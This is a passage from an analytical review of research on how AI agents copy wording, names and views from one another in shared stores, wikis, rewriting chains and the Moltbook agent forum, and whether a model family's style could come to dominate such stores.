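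Usage shares also change quickly. In a survey of more than 15,000 programmers, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 39% used Claude Code at work in May to July, up from 18% in January. Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same period. On OpenRouter, weekly spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's in September, according to Marshall. Spending on Google's models then exceeded spending on Anthropic's on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

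A change in the leading family undoes earlier gains. If A has 70% of the readers for 20 rounds and B has 70% for the next 20, the store ends up exactly where it began. In a store that turns over weekly, the leading family could easily change before its premium had much effect.

A lead may also reinforce itself if people choose models that seem to work for others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played games for them. Users tended to copy the model and general instructions of peers whose assistants earned more. If Claude agents worked better with a store full of Claude notes, similar imitation could raise q as x rose. This remains a guess, because the simulated assistants made moves in games and did not exchange text.

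### Publishing what is typical and publishing what works

Many stores keep a note only if it meets some standard. Riis compares two rules for what enters a public body of text. Under a descriptive rule, agents publish whatever is typical of existing text. Under a normative rule, they publish only what meets a standard, such as a valid proof or a program that passes its tests.

The agents in this theory predict each word from the few words before it. Riis proves that a descriptive rule leads to text with no structure beyond what such a short memory can reproduce, at which point looking further ahead brings no benefit. A normative rule can preserve longer patterns if the standard requires them. In a matched comparison with an alphabet of five symbols, the amount of longer structure fell almost to zero within 40 rounds under the descriptive rule but settled at 2.57 bits under the normative one.

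The standard in that comparison was a randomly generated target, so the longer structure survived because the rule rewarded it, not because it was useful. A store that rewards correct fixes should therefore preserve them, but rewarding notes for sounding professional could preserve one model family's idea of professional prose just as well.

Even a strict test of correctness doesn't remove a family premium if both families' notes pass equally often. The test multiplies the fitness of both by the same number, so R stays at 1.053 and A's style spreads as before among the notes that pass. But if 95% of B's notes work and 90% of A's do, the test raises B's relative fitness by a factor of 1.056, which is enough to cancel the larger premium. Small differences in reliability could thus matter as much as family preference, as long as the store's tests can detect them.

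### Feedback through training

Developers may train new models on the text that agents publish. Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next word learns that text's word probabilities, or the closest match it can represent. It doesn't need to repeat the selection that shaped the text. If 74% of the text continues a certain kind of sentence in A's way, a new model will tend to do so 74% of the time, whichever company trains it. If the model always writes the most likely continuation instead of choosing at random, it will continue the sentence A's way every time.

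Training on a lot of A's text could make a model both write like A and favour A's notes. A's text would become more predictable to the model, and the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested gave more support to text they found predictable. B's newer models might then favour A's notes as well as their own.

Suppose B's agents start giving A's notes half the premium they give their own. A's fitness becomes b + dq + ½d(1 − q), while B's stays the same. With 70% of the readers and the larger premium, R rises from 1.053 to 1.073, and A's share reaches 90% in about 31 rounds instead of 42. A's style would now gain even if each family had half of the readers, with an R of 1.032, because the family premium has partly become a taste that both families share.

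Each step of this loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that the whole loop operates. The link between predictability and support is only a correlation. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow the theory's short-memory rules, and lists forces the theory leaves out, including more elaborate selection of training text and training on rewards. Developers may exclude agents' notes from training data or give them little weight. They also shape a model's style after it has learned to predict text, which could override whatever it picked up from a store.

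Training could also weaken A's advantage. If A's developer changes its style with each release, A's older notes may be less familiar to its new models, which would shrink d even if A keeps its share of the readers. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could train copies of one model on stores with different proportions of A's text, keeping the advice in the notes constant, and measure which notes each copy passes on.

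## What agents have been seen to copy from one another

The effect of repeated selection depends on how closely agents copy what they read, which choice experiments don't measure. Most field records can't be used to measure it either, because they preserve what an agent wrote but not what it could see at the time. The best exception is from June 2026, when agents from OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure left notes for one another on a small public wiki.

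### Notes on a public wiki

The agents were taking a timed test with similar questions about public statistics. Those further along wrote down their questions and answers so that others could prepare. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. A typical agent was active for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, so whatever one group learned could reach the next only through the wiki.

De Marzo and colleagues analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. An agent could look only at the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits across the wiki. The researchers could therefore reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote, and compare that with where it wrote, what it called itself and how it worded its message.

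When agents added to a page that was new to them, 89% of the time they chose one that appeared among the last 100 edits. They chose each of these pages roughly in proportion to its share of those edits. Recent edits mattered much more than the number of earlier writers. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one with a single recent edit. When recent edits were equal, having a few earlier writers roughly doubled a page's chance of being chosen, but having fifty didn't raise it further.

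Agents also copied pieces of one another's usernames, such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout". If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. The 30 most recent names predicted a newcomer's choice far better than the 30 before those, so names went in and out of fashion within days.

### How agents chose their words

To study wording, De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 cases in which two forms compete for the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. They describe an agent's chance of using form A as

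P(A | ρ) = μ(A) + [1 − μ(A) − μ(B)] × ρ

Here ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page. The floor μ(A) is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and μ(B) is the chance that it writes B when the page contains only A. The floors represent the agent's own habits, and it otherwise copies A and B in proportion to how often it sees them.

| Kind of form | Example | Slope | Combined floor |
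|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The slope shows how closely an agent's choice follows the page, with 1 meaning exact proportionality. Under the formula, the slope should equal one minus the combined floor. The measured slopes are higher, especially for typographic habits (0.86, compared with a predicted 0.72), probably because they cover only each agent's first use of a form. The floors also reflect later uses, when an agent may repeat its own earlier wording.

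Suppose a page refers to the fourth round ten times, three times as "R4" and seven times as "#4". Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Suppose also that agents that saw only "R4" would write "#4" 4% of the time, which would make the two rates add up to the average for coined names. The next agent then writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.3, or about 32%, where 0.91 is the weight on copying from the page.

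When a page favoured one form and the most recent uses elsewhere on the wiki favoured another, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page became fairly consistent, but the wiki never settled on one style.

### Common without being preferred

De Marzo and colleagues then tested whether copying alone could produce the patterns they saw. In their simulation, each agent either created a new page, at the rate observed on the wiki, or picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on that page. The agents did not judge whether a page was useful, but each edit moved its page back to the top of the list of recent edits, which made other agents more likely to choose it. About 2.8% of the simulated pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% of the real ones.

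A similar simulation of names, in which agents copied 93% of the pieces and invented the rest, also came close to the real distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 93% figure to match the real number of different pieces and the popularity of the most common one.

A style can therefore also become dominant because agents copy what they see, even if they don't prefer it. For example, Claude agents might have written the first or latest notes in a shared store, and other agents might have copied them. On the wiki, an early lead could decide which of two equally good forms became dominant. A store that sorts notes by votes or confirmations might behave differently, because it makes past popularity visible in a way the wiki didn't.

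The results don't rule out a small preference, though. In the earlier model, the larger family premium multiplied the odds of the majority family's text by 1.053 per round. On an evenly divided page, an effect of that size would raise the chance of an agent choosing that text from 50% to 51.3%, which would be easy to miss in these data. De Marzo and colleagues also know only what agents could see, not what they read. Agents on the same page were working on similar tasks, which might explain some of their shared wording, but probably not their shared use of names that didn't exist before the wiki.

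The record can't show whether agents copy forms more readily when a member of their own model family introduced them, because every agent in it came from one lab. Testing this would require a similar record with agents from at least two families.

If each day's notes copied only those of the day before, as closely as the combined floors imply, a coined name would keep about 62% of any early lead over its long-run share after five days, but a typographic habit would keep only 19%. Coined names therefore persist largely by chance, while habits return to whatever the agents write by default. A model family's house style probably consists mostly of habits, so its agents can keep it common just by writing as they usually do.

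This resembles the effect of restating in the formal model. If we use the combined floors as the share of notes that agents restate, a family with 70% of the agents and the larger premium would have about 79% of the text for coined names and 73% for the other two kinds of form, compared with 70% if there were no preference.

In experiments reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. Whole groups settled on shared names, although each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. Groups could consistently favour certain names even when agents tested alone showed no bias, so testing Claude and GPT agents individually might fail to predict which phrasing a group of them adopts. A committed minority could also overturn an established convention,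 so agents that refuse to change their wording may have disproportionate influence.

### What survives repeated rewriting

On the wiki, agents wrote new messages alongside old ones. In transmission chains, such as those in the telephone-game experiment, each agent sees only the previous agent's version, so any change passes to the next agent.

Perez and colleagues ran their chains for 50 steps with six models, and estimated where each chain was heading by fitting a straight line:

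final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the result towards I/(1 − s), the chain's attractor. For example, if I is 90 words and s is 0.25, the attractor is 120 words. A 200-word text shrinks to 140 words after one chain and to 125 after a second. If s is close to zero, the original text barely affects the result.

The attractors differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. After enough rewriting, a note's length may therefore depend more on the models that rewrote it than on the model that first wrote it. Part of this style seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Models with this training settled on texts that were shorter and harder to read than those from the same models without it.

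How much a text changed also depended on the task. It changed least when agents had to rephrase it without altering the meaning, more when they had to take inspiration from it, and most when they had to continue it. So an agent that restates a Stripe note would preserve more of it than one that uses the note as a starting point for its own advice.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) examined what gets lost when agents pass a text along a chain. Gemini 3 Flash read a 195-word news article about library renovations and had to share the important parts with the next agent, which did the same, for 100 steps. Across 100 such chains, an average of about nine of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The final texts were about 50 words long.

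The city's name survived in every chain, and money and quantities also lasted well. Quotations, claims and expressions of doubt disappeared much faster, with half of them gone within one to three steps. If agents passed on a note about a Stripe fix in this way, the company's name would probably survive, but a warning that the fix might not work for older accounts could disappear almost at once. Rewriting may preserve some of a note's advice but remove the information readers need to judge it.

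Differences in tone mostly disappeared too. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. The versions started 4.8 points apart on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, they were 0.6 points apart, all close to 4.4. In another test, a text that presented three views on data privacy became more like a framework, with lists the original didn't have. On average, fewer than one of the three views remained.

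The agents in these results were told to share what is important, which encourages them to shorten the text. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that models repeatedly translating news articles into another language and back preserved more when they were given a stricter instruction or when their output was made less random. With almost no randomness, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off.

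Newer models still lose information when they write their own summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in chains where each agent had only a short account of what came before, and all six lost knowledge at the handoffs. When an agent that could read the full record wrote the same note, it recovered most of what had been lost. A shared store might therefore preserve more if it kept the original records alongside the notes.

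### Chains that mix models

Each chain in the main experiment by Perez and colleagues used a single model, and Ghafouri and Ferrara used Gemini throughout. These chains show how one model's tendencies accumulate, but not whether text passes more easily between models of the same family. When Perez and colleagues mixed Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B in an additional experiment, the attractor often, but not always, fell between those of the two models.

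Mohamed and colleagues also combined Llama and Mistral models. In French translation, the mixed chain distorted articles slightly more than either model alone. In Thai, it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama, the stronger of the two. Mixing also increased the losses when models rephrased articles in English, and adding a Gemma model increased them further. But adding Gemma to the translation chains slowed the loss of facts. The models' abilities seem to matter at least as much as whether they belong to the same family.

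*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using chains of three agents built from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some chains combined all three models, covering every possible order, and others used one model three times. Each agent read official evidence about whether voters should recall a Taiwanese politician, then gave a stance on a seven-point scale and a short reason. The first agent also saw ten social media comments, most of them in favour of the recall. The next agent received the first one's stance and reason, described only as the view of "a previous commentator".

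In 366 of 576 handoffs, the view passed on differed from the stance the receiving model had taken when it saw only the official evidence. In those cases, agents adopted the view 76% of the time when it came from a copy of the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different model. No label identified the sender, so this looks like the kind of effect the conjecture requires. If agents accepted notes at these rates, text from their own model would have 1.4 times the fitness of other text.

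However, the comparison isn't entirely fair. A handoff between copies entered the analysis only if the first copy had moved away from the model's usual stance on that case. The model may be easily persuaded on such cases, which would make the second copy more likely to change its stance too. A different model may have disagreed about the evidence from the start. Hsu and colleagues found that the initial disagreements were about equally large in both groups, but they may not have been equally easy to resolve. A fairer test would give the same receiver the same stance on the same case, with reasons written by different models.

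The effect was also much less clear across whole chains. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments shifted the later agents' stances by 0.116 points in single-model chains and 0.079 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment used only one model from each company, so it can't show whether Claude Sonnet would treat a view from Claude Opus like one from a copy of itself.

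Most of the influence passed through the written reasons. When agents received only the previous agent's stance and stated confidence, the average shift in later agents' stances fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Agents that had seen the comments repeated a specific claim from them in only 5% of their reasons. Their reasons were still more negative in tone, which suggests that agents can pass on a slant without repeating the words that caused it.

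Coding agents can also use work by other families. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), Qwen, Gemma and Mistral's Devstral models took over one another's unfinished programming tasks. In all nine pairings, agents needed fewer steps when they could read the previous agent's record than when they had only the code. The best handoff format depended on which model received it. A family could therefore gain an advantage if its models write notes in a format they also use well, even if they don't prefer their own family's prose.

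### Copying another family's style

An agent can also adopt another model's style while it works. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model write the first four replies of a conversation and another continue it. The second model's replies became more like the first's. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the whole conversation, a classifier correctly identified 97% of its replies as not written by Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, that rate fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet's smaller relative, it fell from 87% to 54%.

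To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies while keeping the next request the same. Putting them into another model's words removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the new replies more like that model's instead. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies came from the earlier conversation, so the models weren't copying whole passages.

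The effect varied by model. Three smaller open models moved a long way towards the style of whichever model they replaced. When Tian reversed the handoff, Sonnet moved less and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly at all. If both kinds of model read from the same store, a style could spread from the models that shift less to those that shift more, regardless of family.

Tian's experiment placed the earlier replies where the model's own would normally be, which probably encourages imitation more than notes from a shared store would. But agents on the wiki also copied text they hadn't written, so the effect isn't limited to conversations. Copying makes it harder to measure how common a family's text is, because a note that reads like Claude's might come from a DeepSeek agent that had been reading Claude's notes.

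Some wording may survive when models from different families take turns rewriting it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) alternated GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that some sentences still reappeared word for word. Phrasing that both models tend to produce could spread through a mixed group without being specific to either family.

### What votes and replies follow on Moltbook

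Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents write posts, comment on them and vote, but their votes are weak evidence of what they like to read, and so of whether they prefer text from their own model family.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. A post's length barely correlated with its number of votes (0.06). Its number of comments correlated more strongly with votes (0.32), probably because votes made the post more visible, which brought comments. More than 97% of comments received no votes.

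Length mattered more for whether a post got any response. About 17% of posts with ten words or fewer got one, compared with 85% of those with at least 500. Posts by agents with high scores from earlier votes also did well. But the comments had little to do with the posts. They shared at most about 3% of their vocabulary with the posts, and half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A post's position in the feed seems to have triggered many of these comments, much as recent edits attracted writers on the wiki.

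Many agents follow a checklist that they regularly download from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in that checklist. A change in voting could therefore come from a change in the instructions rather than in any model's preferences.

Shared instructions and copied templates could also explain why so much of the text looks alike, even if agents don't prefer the style they reproduce. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 30% of posts had a title that appeared at least three times, and that 130 of the 189 larger communities had recognisable patterns of posting. More than half of all posts were commands for creating or trading a digital token, and most of these came from a single day. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) attributes much of the conversation on Moltbook to what is in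 each agent's context when it writes, including its instructions and the description of its identity.

Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post, which would mean that votes affect what the site contains. But they measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one, and that share would also be high if early posts attracted more votes. The result doesn't establish that votes encouraged the agents to write.

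It is often unclear whether an agent or a person decided what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed at the time, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li used the regularity of posting times to separate agents that ran on a schedule from those that people prompted. By this test, 15% of the agents with enough posts to test looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Irregular timing alone can't show who was in control, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found it among the most active agents, but interpreted their bursts of activity, often less than a second apart, as automation.

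The conjecture is hard to test, mainly because researchers don't know which model each agent uses. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents on Moltbook may run on Claude, GPT, Gemini or several models at once, and their configuration files stay on their owners' machines. *Interaction Theater* (2026), another study of the site, had no access to the agents' models or instructions either.

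Guessing an agent's model from its style would be unreliable, given how far Tian's models moved towards the text they had read. It could even create the pattern researchers were looking for. If a DeepSeek agent had picked up Claude's style, researchers would count it as a Claude agent, and its votes for Claude's posts would look like a preference for its own family.
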